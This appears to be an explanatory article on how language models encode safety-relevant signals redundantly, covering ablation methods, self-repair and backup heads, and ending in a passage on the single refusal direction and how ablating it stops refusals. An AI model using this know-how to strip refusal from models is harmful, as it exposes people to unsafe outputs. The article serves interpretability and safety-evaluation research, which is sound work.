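# Redundant encoding of safety-relevant signals in neural networks

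## What redundancy means in a neural network and how it is tested

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs are right. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, take in text and predict what comes next. To do this, they compute many intermediate quantities, some of which matter for safety. For example, one may track whether a request is harmful and should be refused, and another whether the text looks like a test of the model or ordinary use.

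Redundant encoding means that a network carries a safety-relevant signal through more than one channel, so that the signal still has its effect when one channel is removed. A channel is any part of the network that an experimenter can remove separately. Airliners have a similar redundancy, with several hydraulic systems so that one leak does not disable the controls. Those systems are documented in the aircraft's drawings, but a language model's channels are produced by training, so researchers have to find out by experiment how many there are. The number matters because one small change to the network can eliminate a refusal that depends on a single channel. It also matters when developers want to erase a signal, which may remain in a channel they did not examine.

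### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds a result back, so the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. The stream does no computing itself. The vector has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

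The network alternates between two kinds of layer. An attention layer consists of heads, which move information between positions. For example, a head can bring information to the end of a question from a word twenty positions earlier. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately, passing the vector through thousands of simple units called neurons. In the simplest version, a neuron outputs zero until its input crosses a threshold. After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

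A direction is a vector r of length one in the same space as the residual stream. If h is the stream's activation at some position, the product h·r measures how much of h lies along r. For example, with two entries instead of thousands, if h = (5, 5) and r = (0.6, 0.8), then h·r = 3 + 4 = 7. If h·r is high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones, the direction carries a harmfulness signal, at least in the sense that an observer can read it there. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first, splits h into a sum of many learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once.

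A signal can be decodable from a network's activations even if the network does not use it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their worked example. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable at that layer, but an earlier layer might be causing both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then they affect refusal under the conditions tested. This does not show that they are the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold on untested prompts.

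### Four things that go by one name

Researchers use "redundancy" for at least four different situations, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The simplest form of apparent redundancy is copying forward. Elhage and colleagues explain that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer deletes it. So if a head in layer 10 writes "harmful" into the stream, an experimenter can read it at layer 11 and at every layer up to layer 40. All thirty readings come from one channel, so cancelling the head's output at layer 10 removes them all.

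Parallel pathways are channels that are all active in the intact network and can each carry the signal to the output. Philosophers call this pattern overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses their standard example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle still breaks if only Suzy's throw or only Billy's is removed, so an investigator who removes one cause at a time will conclude that neither rock broke it.

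Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model and thought that several causes of one effect usually add up, with each contributing enough to detect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a candidate from Llama-2 7B. While that model reasons step by step, several pathways write the answer into the residual stream at once, each drawing on a different part of the text (the question, the worked examples, or the reasoning so far). The paper treats these pathways as interchangeable. But pathways that write the same answer at the same time may not each be able to deliver it alone, and showing that they can requires removal experiments.

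A backup component contributes little in the intact network but more after another component is removed. In Mueller's version of the rock-throwing story, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had not thrown. Self-repair, in which later parts of a network offset some of the damage from removing a component, often works this way.

Many directions can read the same signal. A researcher can fit several detectors to the same activations, get a different direction each time, and find all of them accurate, even if none of those directions affects the model's behavior.

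Only parallel pathways and backup components give the behaviour another route to the output. Copies and extra readings are easy to mistake for them because they also leave a signal detectable after it is erased in one place.

### Ways of removing a channel

Ablating a channel means replacing its contribution with a value that does not depend on what the channel computed for the current input, then comparing the network's outputs before and after the replacement. The choice of replacement value affects the result more than one might expect.

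Zero ablation, the simplest method, replaces an activation with zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats the usual objection that zero is an arbitrary point. For example, zero is outside the usual range of a neuron whose activation normally stays between 4 and 6.

Mean ablation replaces a channel's value with its average over some set of inputs. An ablated attention head still writes its average output and loses only the part that varies with the input, which is why *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats this as the conservative choice. However, which part varies depends on the set of inputs. If every request in the set is harmful, the average contains the harmfulness signal and the ablation leaves it in place. The average can also be a value that never occurs. Mueller relays an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda in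 which the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle, but their mean is the circle's centre.

Resample ablation replaces the channel's value with its value on another, randomly drawn input, and repeats this over many draws. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) rates this method as probably the most principled because every inserted value is one the channel actually takes. Resampling averages the effects of these values, whereas mean ablation averages the values themselves. Suppose a behaviour needs a channel to be at 2 or more, and the channel is at 0 on half of all inputs and at 3 on the rest. Mean ablation sets the channel to 1.5, so the behaviour never occurs, while resampling lets it occur half the time.

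Directional ablation subtracts from an activation its component along one direction:

h' = h − (h·r)r

In the earlier example, h' = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), so h'·r is zero. The method removes only the component along r, so a slightly wrong r leaves part of the signal behind. Suppose the network's signal has strength s and lies along (1, 0), but the researcher estimates its direction as (0.8, 0.6). Ablating the estimated direction turns (s, 0) into (0.36s, −0.48s). More than a third of the signal along (1, 0) is still available to later layers, and a researcher could easily mistake this remainder of a poorly estimated first channel for a second one.

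Removing a channel can also do harm unrelated to what the channel contributed. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which is the loss of information about the input, from spoofing, which is the insertion of false information. Spoofing makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts the network into a state it was not trained to handle. They estimated the damage from spoofing by searching for the constant replacement value that hurts performance least. Any such constant deletes the information completely, so any extra damage from another method must come from the value it inserts. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, with sentences in which the model has to supply the right one of two names. For the median component, the least harmful constant did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling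 and 11% as much as zeroing. Most of the damage measured by the standard methods on this task therefore came from spoofing, and resampling did more damage than mean ablation.

This ranking does not hold for every network. In image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that replacing activations with zero did significantly less damage than replacing them with their mean. A conclusion about redundancy that holds under only one replacement value may be an artifact of that value.

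### Interchange, steering, and what counts as necessary or sufficient

An interchange test replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on a matched input and checks whether the output changes to match. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the steps with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component with its saved value, and checks whether "Paris" has become more likely relative to "Rome". For refusal, the pair would be a harmful request and a harmless one in nearly the same words. To swap only the part of the activation along a unit vector r, the experimenter replaces h with h' = h − (h·r)r + (g·r)r, where h is the original activation and g is the activation on the other input.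 The test misses components that respond the same way to both prompts.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the current definitions of necessity and sufficiency: a component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Moving the harmless activation into the harmful run tests whether the component is necessary, and moving the harmful activation into the harmless run tests whether it is sufficient.

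Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why neither result implies the other. If an output needs both A and B, removing either one breaks it, and restoring only one doesn't repair it. If the output needs only A or B, removing one has no effect, and restoring one is enough. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third gate, the ADDER, which sums its inputs. They conclude that searches based on removal, the most common kind, recover AND and ADDER gates in full but not OR gates. Redundancy is an OR gate, so these searches are poorly suited to finding it.

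A component can also pass a sufficiency test while relying on work done by earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which an early head fetches "Nobel" and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, even though the head is necessary, because the neuron's restored value already includes the information the head fetched. The test locates a place where the signal has been combined, but doesn't explain the computation upstream. More generally, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the measured effect of swapping one component includes an interaction term that depends on the state of the other components. Components that matter only under certain conditions can therefore be missed or look more important than they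 are.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction, h' = h + αr, to strengthen or weaken a signal. If a model starts refusing harmless requests under steering, the direction can produce refusal at that strength. This doesn't show that the network ever reaches that strength without steering. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some published experiments multiply feature values by up to fifteen.

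Grant and colleagues also built a tiny network in which steering gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. The network sorts inputs into classes A and B by adding up three neurons, and a positive total means A. The third neuron stays at zero on every natural input. Grant and colleagues took the average difference between A activations and B activations, a common way to compute a steering direction, and added it to the B activations. Both B inputs flipped to A, but for one of them the entire total of 0.5 came from the third neuron. The intervention had activated a pathway that the network never uses on natural inputs, and an experimenter who looked only at the output would have taken the flip as confirmation. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered activation back into the range of natural A activations, the effect disappeared.

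In real models, averaged differences, sparse autoencoders and interchange tests have all been found to shift activations away from their natural distribution. This is often harmless, since the part that shifted may not affect later layers. But redundancy tests are especially vulnerable because they check whether an unused route takes over, and an artificial route created by the shift can take over too.

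### A worked example with two channels

Suppose a model refuses whenever a + b is at least 2, where a and b are the strengths of two channels. A clearly harmful request sets both to 3, and a borderline one sets both to 1.5. A second model has the same threshold but only one channel, which the clearly harmful request sets to 6.

| Intervention | Two channels, clear request | Two channels, borderline request | One channel, clear request |
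|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 3 = 6, refuses | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, refuses | 6, refuses |
| One channel set to zero | 3, refuses | 1.5, complies | 0, complies |
| Both channels set to zero | 0, complies | 0, complies | (no second channel) |
| Every channel halved | 3, refuses | 1.5, complies | 3, refuses |

On the clear request, the two-channel model is redundant because it still refuses when either channel is removed and stops refusing only when both are. On the borderline request, removing either channel is enough to stop the refusal. The same adder therefore behaves like an OR gate on the first request and an AND gate on the second, although only the request has changed. Whether refusal in this model is redundant depends on which requests are specified.

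The single channel of strength 6 survives being halved because its margin above the threshold is 4 and halving removes only 3. It has no second route, so removing it completely leaves the signal below the threshold. An evaluator who only weakened the signal could not tell the two models apart on clear requests, because they give identical results.

Margin and redundancy are different but related properties. If channel a is lost, the model still refuses only if b alone reaches the threshold of 2, so redundancy requires each channel to reach the threshold by itself. If the same total of 6 is split into 5 and 1, the margin is still 4, but the model no longer refuses when the larger channel is lost.

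A backup component gives the same pattern of passes and failures in removal tests as parallel pathways. Suppose component a contributes 3 to the refusal score and component b contributes 0, but b rises to 3 whenever a is missing. Refusal survives the removal of either component but not both. The two cases differ in the underlying score, because removing a lowers it from 6 to 3 with parallel pathways but leaves it at 3 with a backup. Removing a while holding b at its value in the intact network also separates them. Refusal survives if b is a parallel pathway, since b stays at 3, and ends if b is a backup, since b stays at 0.

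This is a good reason to record a continuous measure as well as whether the model refused. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the logits of two competing answers. They warn that a pass-or-fail measure can make an important contributor look irrelevant if its effect falls short of the threshold, and can make one of many contributors look decisive if it happens to push the result over. They add that probabilities also distort effects, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

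The example also shows how mean ablation can go wrong. Averaging each channel over equal numbers of clearly harmful requests (value 3) and harmless ones (value 0) gives a replacement value of 1.5. Ablating both channels this way gives a score of 3, so the model still refuses. The replacement values cause these refusals, since the model also refuses every harmless request under the same ablation. Without checking harmless requests, a researcher might mistake the refusals for evidence of a third channel.

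### The tests an evaluator needs

A natural first test is to remove one channel completely. If the behaviour stops, the channel was necessary on those inputs under that method of removal. It may not be the whole mechanism, because the behaviour may also require other channels, as with an AND gate. Part of the effect may also come from spoofing, where the removal feeds misleading values to later layers. Removing a comparable component elsewhere and checking that the network still performs unrelated tasks helps to rule out spoofing.

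If the behaviour survives the removal, we can conclude much less. The channel may be irrelevant, one of several parallel pathways, or covered by a backup. Its share may also have been smaller than the margin, or the removal may have been incomplete. Studying the intact network more closely cannot always show which explanation is correct. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed individually. They differ only once the primary channel is gone.

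So the evaluator also has to remove channels together and measure how much the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages. On the name task in GPT-2-small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the main heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports a fourteenfold ratio in small networks that sort lists. Removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1% on average, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8%. But that ratio compares the joint loss with the average single loss. The fair comparison is with the sum, which grows with the number of components, so the excess is smaller than fourteenfold.

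*The Communication Map of a Transformer* calls this kind of excess the signature of redundancy, but the two-channel example suggests that redundancy does not always produce it in the score. Removing either channel lowers the score by 3 and removing both lowers it by 6, so there is no excess, even though refusal is redundant on clear requests. When the channels' effects simply add, the excess appears only on a measure with a threshold, whereas a backup produces it in the score itself.

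When joint removal ends the behaviour, the removed set included at least one part of every route that mattered. This does not show that each part could have produced the behaviour alone, which requires an interchange test for sufficiency. The behaviour may also have ended because of how many parts were removed rather than which ones, since removing more parts generally does more harm. To control for this, Gong and colleagues sampled 5,000 random trios of heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real primary heads in depth and in the damage and overall change to the output caused by their removal. Their method identified the known backups with a score of about 0.94 after the real primary heads were removed, compared with 0.40 after the matched trios were removed, where 0.5 is chance.

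When the behaviour survives joint removal, there may be a further route, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly. Twenty channels form 190 pairs and over a million possible sets. Mueller points out that backups are easier to find, because one can remove the known components and look for others that have become important. Parallel pathways offer no such starting point, so he advises injecting activity into silent components as well as ablating active ones. Finding nothing is also only weak evidence that no other route exists. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, removed the circuit it had found in each of four models, searched again and found almost nothing. The paper takes this as evidence against a strong, compact backup, but explicitly not against redundancy spread thinly over many connections.

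Graded removal measures the margin by scaling a channel down in steps and noting where the behaviour fails. With the single channel of strength 6, the behaviour fails once the channel drops below a third of its normal strength. With two channels of strength 3, it fails at the same point if both are scaled down together, but never if only one is. Scaling the whole signal therefore gives the margin but not the number of channels. Finding that number also requires scaling each channel to zero separately.

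Testers need to repeat all of these removals near the operational limit, the conditions under which the behaviour starts to fail, such as borderline requests, reduced numerical precision or very long inputs. Suppose one of these conditions weakens every channel in the example by 40%. On a clear request, each channel falls from 3 to 1.8, so the total is 3.6 and the intact model still refuses. But removing either channel now leaves 1.8, and the model complies. Testing only the intact model would not reveal this loss of redundancy.

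## Components that compensate when another is removed

Researchers first measured redundancy in language models on tasks unrelated to safety, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Because these tasks have one right answer, an experimenter can measure how much removing a component reduces the model's performance. The reduction was often much smaller than the component's own contribution, because later parts of the network changed their output in ways that offset the loss.

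### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". The score was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences, the score averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

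Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, replacing the activations along one path at a time with those from sentences with unrelated names. Three late heads, which Wang and colleagues called Name Mover Heads, raised the score the most. They attend mainly to the right name, meaning they draw their information from that word's position, and they copy the name to the output. Two other heads lowered the right name's logit.

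Removing all three Name Movers at once lowered the score by only 5%. The removal used mean ablation, which replaced each Name Mover's output with its average over sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names, so only the identity of the name was deleted.

Other heads had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight with the largest effect after the removal and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. Four closely resembled the Name Movers, two copied both names equally, and two responded mainly to the wrong name. The two heads that had been suppressing the right name also did so less, and one began to promote it.

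The circuit of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues assembled, including the backups, was still incomplete. They tested it by removing the same heads from the full model and from a stripped model that kept only the circuit. If the circuit contained everything that matters, the two models would score about the same after each removal. The scores were similar when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case turned up sets of heads whose removal left the scores up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the normal score.

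### Suppression that stops when its target disappears

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the two heads that lower the right name's logit and found that it has a more general function on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", early layers of GPT-2 small tend to predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

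On the name task, the Name Movers raise the score for "Mary" and the suppression heads partly reverse that increase. Removing the Name Movers leaves little to suppress, so the suppression heads lower the score less and it partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the recovery among later heads to the two suppression heads.

The backup heads attend less to a name while the Name Movers are copying it, and more once the copying stops. McDougall and colleagues tested whether the backup heads are responding to the direction in the residual stream that raises the name's logit. They deleted this direction from the Name Movers' output before the later heads could read it, and most backup heads hardly changed. Some other part of the Name Movers' output must be suppressing their attention to the name, but the experiment did not identify it.

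### The Hydra effect

Findings from GPT-2 small are hard to generalise because the model was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network so that it cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced the backup heads.

*The Hydra Effect* looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. The prompts were 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one to be completed with Honus Wagner's sport (baseball). The researchers removed one whole layer at a time by resample ablation, replacing its output with values from 15 other prompts. For each layer, they compared the direct effect, which is how much the layer's output by itself adds to the predicted word's logit, with the total effect, which is how much that logit falls when the layer is removed.

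For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 raise the answer's logit more, while the other later attention layers barely changed. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading word's logit, also lowered it less. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

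The Hydra effect is named after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, but the name fits only part of the response. Attention layers did much of the compensating when early layers were removed, and MLP layers did most of it when deeper layers were removed. When layer 23 of 32 was removed, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers suppressing the logit less. The compensation for that layer was also very predictable, with the size of the layer's direct effect explaining 92% of the variation. On average, compensation was never complete, and removing any layer beyond the thirteenth still lowered the logit.

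The result shows that self-repair does not require dropout, although dropout may still strengthen it in models that use it.

### A measure for single heads

Removing a whole layer is drastic, and factual statements are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed single heads while models read ordinary text. Their measure starts from the fact that the residual stream is a sum. If the final normalisation stays fixed, the logit of the correct next token is a sum too, with one term for each component. A head's term is its direct effect, DE. If nothing else reacted, removing the head would change the logit by −DE, so the repair is the difference between the actual change and that prediction:

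self-repair = Δlogit + DE

For example, suppose a head has DE = 2.0 and the logit changes by −0.5 when an experimenter removes it. The self-repair is −0.5 + 2.0 = 1.5, so later components made up for 75% of the head's direct effect. (The formula assumes that the replacement output has no direct effect of its own, which is roughly true of output resampled from unrelated text.)

Self-repair of 75% does not mean that the network has a second route for the signal. Two very different networks can give this result:

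| | Head and suppressor | Head and backup |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 2.0 + 0 = 2.0 |
| Head removed | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Change in logit | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Self-repair | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the first network, the head contributed only 0.5 to the output, and nothing carries the answer after its removal. In the second, a backup still contributes 1.5. Removing the second component as well distinguishes the two cases, because it lowers the output by another 1.5 in the second network but has no further effect in the first. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the main heads and their backups together did much more damage than the separate removals would predict, so at least some of the backups are genuine. Refusal features that become active only after others are removed also raise the question of whether they are genuine backups.

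Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, including Llama-7B. They mostly used a million tokens of text for each model and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, because a head has little effect on most text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial.

The repair was also very noisy. The same head could be almost fully repaired on one token and hardly at all on another. On some tokens the repair exceeded the direct effect, so the model predicted better without the head. On others, later components performed worse after the removal, which Rushing and Nanda count as breakage. One head in Pythia-410M had a sizeable direct effect that was not clearly related to how much worse the model predicted without it. They concluded that no simple rule, such as "late heads are repaired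 by 70%", could hold, and that a single mechanism was unlikely.

### Normalisation and a few neurons

Some of the repair involves no compensating component at all. Just before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size, a step called LayerNorm. A head that strongly predicts the right token usually points the same way as much of the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The network then divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it, then for a head with no components after it

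Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the logit is 10, a head's direct effect (DE) is 2.0 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.05, the first term adds 0.5 and the second subtracts 2.1, so the logit falls by 1.6. The self-repair is 0.4, or 20% of the direct effect, even though no other head or neuron changed its output.

For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that LayerNorm's divisor shrank on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all tokens under zero ablation. Across models and layers, LayerNorm made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They capped each token's value between 0 and 100% before averaging because the raw percentages were too extreme. They advise reading the result as a sign that the mechanism exists. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

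Neurons in the last MLP layer account for more of the repair, and a small number of them do a large part of it. After one late head was removed from Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in this layer, the single most helpful neuron restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many such neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit and, like the suppression heads, lowered it less after the removal. The neurons that helped varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so an experimenter would have no fixed set of repair neurons to remove.

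Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) have since measured each compensation mechanism separately on the name task, in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. When they removed the ten strongest name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, the network made up for 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Increased contributions by other heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51 of this and weaker suppression for 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. When they removed twenty or more heads, other heads and MLP layers contributed at least twice as much as weaker suppression did.

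### Why a network would repair itself

*The Hydra Effect* suggests that the ability to compensate for a removed head may help during training, even though nobody removes heads from a model in ordinary use. If weight updates occasionally break a component, a network that tolerates the breakage will do better, and the result would be a kind of natural dropout. The paper labels this a conjecture, and its experiments do not test it.

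Suppression has a more ordinary explanation, which is that it is useful in the intact network. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the direct effect of their suppression head made GPT-2 small's predictions underconfident instead of overconfident. If such heads exist to counteract earlier ones, their weaker suppression after an earlier head is removed is a side effect of that function. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, which fits this account. They offer this account as one of several possibilities, since they did not observe the heads forming.

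Genuine backups need a different explanation, and Rushing and Nanda favour one called iterative inference. On this view, the residual stream holds an estimate of the final answer, which each layer refines. Several heads can make the same correction, but each makes it only if earlier heads have not. If an experimenter removes the head that normally makes the correction, a later head makes it instead.

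The backup heads in GPT-2 small sometimes copy names in ordinary text even when no component has been removed, so they do not act only as backups. They also started copying names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the Name Movers normally receive. Some heads also respond to their own output. One head in GPT-2 medium contributed less when Rushing and Nanda added its output to the residual stream before it ran.

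They also give evidence against iterative inference. Many known circuits need particular heads to act in a particular order, which does not look like repeated refinement of a prediction. They had also noticed that induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it last time, showed little repair, but they had not tested this systematically.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* makes the second observation less certain. In each of several models, it removed the five heads that behaved most like induction heads. The models lost between 3.6% and 63.7% of their gain on repeated text, and GPT-2 large and GPT-2 medium (4.7%) lost the least. These small losses may not be due to self-repair either. The related group of heads in GPT-2 large has 184 members, and many of them may have been doing the same work in parallel before the removal.

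### Whether the repair is an artefact of removal

A third possibility is that the experiments themselves cause much of the compensation they measure, through the spoofing described earlier. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repair themselves purposefully, but the LayerNorm result made them more cautious. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the residual stream most, or holding the LayerNorm divisor fixed when removing a component.

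In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) take this criticism much further. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to answer "true" or "false" to a set of statements. The statements came in pairs that differed in one detail, which made one true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer.

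Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps between their values on the two statements, instead of deleting them. They call the position on this scale the dose, λ. At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value on the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between and supports neither answer. At each step they measured how much every other component under study supported the right answer.

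A backup that switches on only when the main neuron fails should stay flat at first and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues found roughly straight lines instead:

E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the component's support for the right answer, "own" is the part that does not depend on the dose, and γ is the slope. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so their support rose as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the response at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.

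Ahmad and colleagues call the components with negative slopes counterweights. They conclude that the opposition already exists before a component is removed, and that the removal lifts it rather than switching anything on. They report the same for the name task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule and all seven were counterweights.

The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch but weaker evidence against redundancy, because a counterweight can be either of the two cases in the table above, and the slope alone cannot distinguish them. If γ = −1.5, a component with own = 0 contributes −1.5 in the intact network and 0 once the main signal is neutral, so it is a suppressor. A component with own = 1.5 contributes 0 in the intact network and 1.5 once the signal is neutral, so it is a backup. Ahmad and colleagues also studied one task at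 a single answer position, and they chose their components by looking for vocabulary related to truth and falsity.

Setting a neuron to zero does not necessarily delete its signal. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Measured from the midpoint of 4, the true statement gives a dose of +1, the false one gives −1, and setting the neuron to zero gives −4. This sends the rest of the network a "false" signal four times as strong as the real false statement does. Mean ablation gives a nearly neutral dose on average, but the dose can be far from neutral on individual pairs. Under resampling, the dose depends on which input the experimenter draws. Some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed could come from these uncontrolled doses.

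The two papers also differ on how much LayerNorm contributes. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to it. The figures are hard to compare because Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's whole output, while Ahmad and colleagues moved neurons between values tied to real inputs, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream. One would expect this gap if LayerNorm repair were largely a by-product of deletion.

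### Larger models repair less on the name task

Most of the early results come from small models. Comparing models of different sizes is difficult because removing the same number of heads, such as the ten strongest name-copying heads, removes a different amount of direct contribution in different models. Gupta and colleagues therefore adjusted the removal in each of six Pythia models until the lost direct contribution was about 0.8 logits. They then repeated the removals while freezing the most responsive backup heads at their values in the intact network, and again while also freezing the suppression heads.

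| Model size (parameters) | Direct contribution removed | Fall in score | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

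The scores of the three smallest models rose slightly. In the three largest, more than half of the damage reached the output.

The frozen runs suggest that the smallest and largest models compensate in different ways as well as by different amounts. At 410 million parameters, freezing the backup heads reduced the repair by 0.15 logits and freezing the suppressors too reduced it by another 0.65, so most of the repair came from weaker suppression. At 12 billion, the corresponding reductions were 0.30 and 0.14. The protection from backup heads therefore does not decline steadily with size. It does seem to be spread across more heads in larger models. One head supplied 90% of the positive response at 1 billion parameters, while 34 heads shared it at 12 billion, so a search for a single backup head in the largest model would miss most of the response.

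The larger models have less suppression to release. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, the suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final score, compared with 0.2 logits, or 5%, at 12 billion. Gupta and colleagues also measured the score after each layer. In the four smaller models it rises above its final value and then falls back, while in the two largest it peaks at the output. They propose that small models overshoot and need late suppression to bring the score back down. Suppression and overshoot broadly developed together in the four models they followed through training, but the researchers did not intervene on either. The size of the overshoot also depends on the method used to read the score from intermediate layers.

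This trend seems to conflict with the induction-head result, where larger GPT-2 models lost less. But that experiment removed five heads from every model, which is a much smaller share of the 720 heads in GPT-2 large than of the 144 in GPT-2 small. Comparing models with matched damage is fairer. Size is unlikely to be the only factor, since the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the loss on its middle layers while Pythia-6.9B restored about a third, though the task and the kind of removal also differed. None of the models in these experiments has more than 12 billion parameters.

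Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend when they rounded the weights of the name-copying heads to 4-bit precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run, instead of removing the heads. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% at 410 million parameters to 91% at 12 billion, with some variation in between. A small model's tolerance of this kind of damage is therefore poor evidence that a larger model from the same family will tolerate it.

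## The refusal direction: one signal or several

Researchers have applied the same kind of removal test to refusal, and the best-known result seems to show little redundancy. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that one direction in the residual stream controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Later work found several such directions in a single model. Both findings can be true of the same network, because the number of directions that control a signal can differ from the number of channels that carry it.

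### One direction in thirteen models

To find the direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the residual stream over each set. The difference between the averages is a candidate direction:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

Each combination of a layer and a token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply gives one candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on another 64 instructions. They kept the one that did most to stop refusals when removed and to cause refusals when added, while changing little else.

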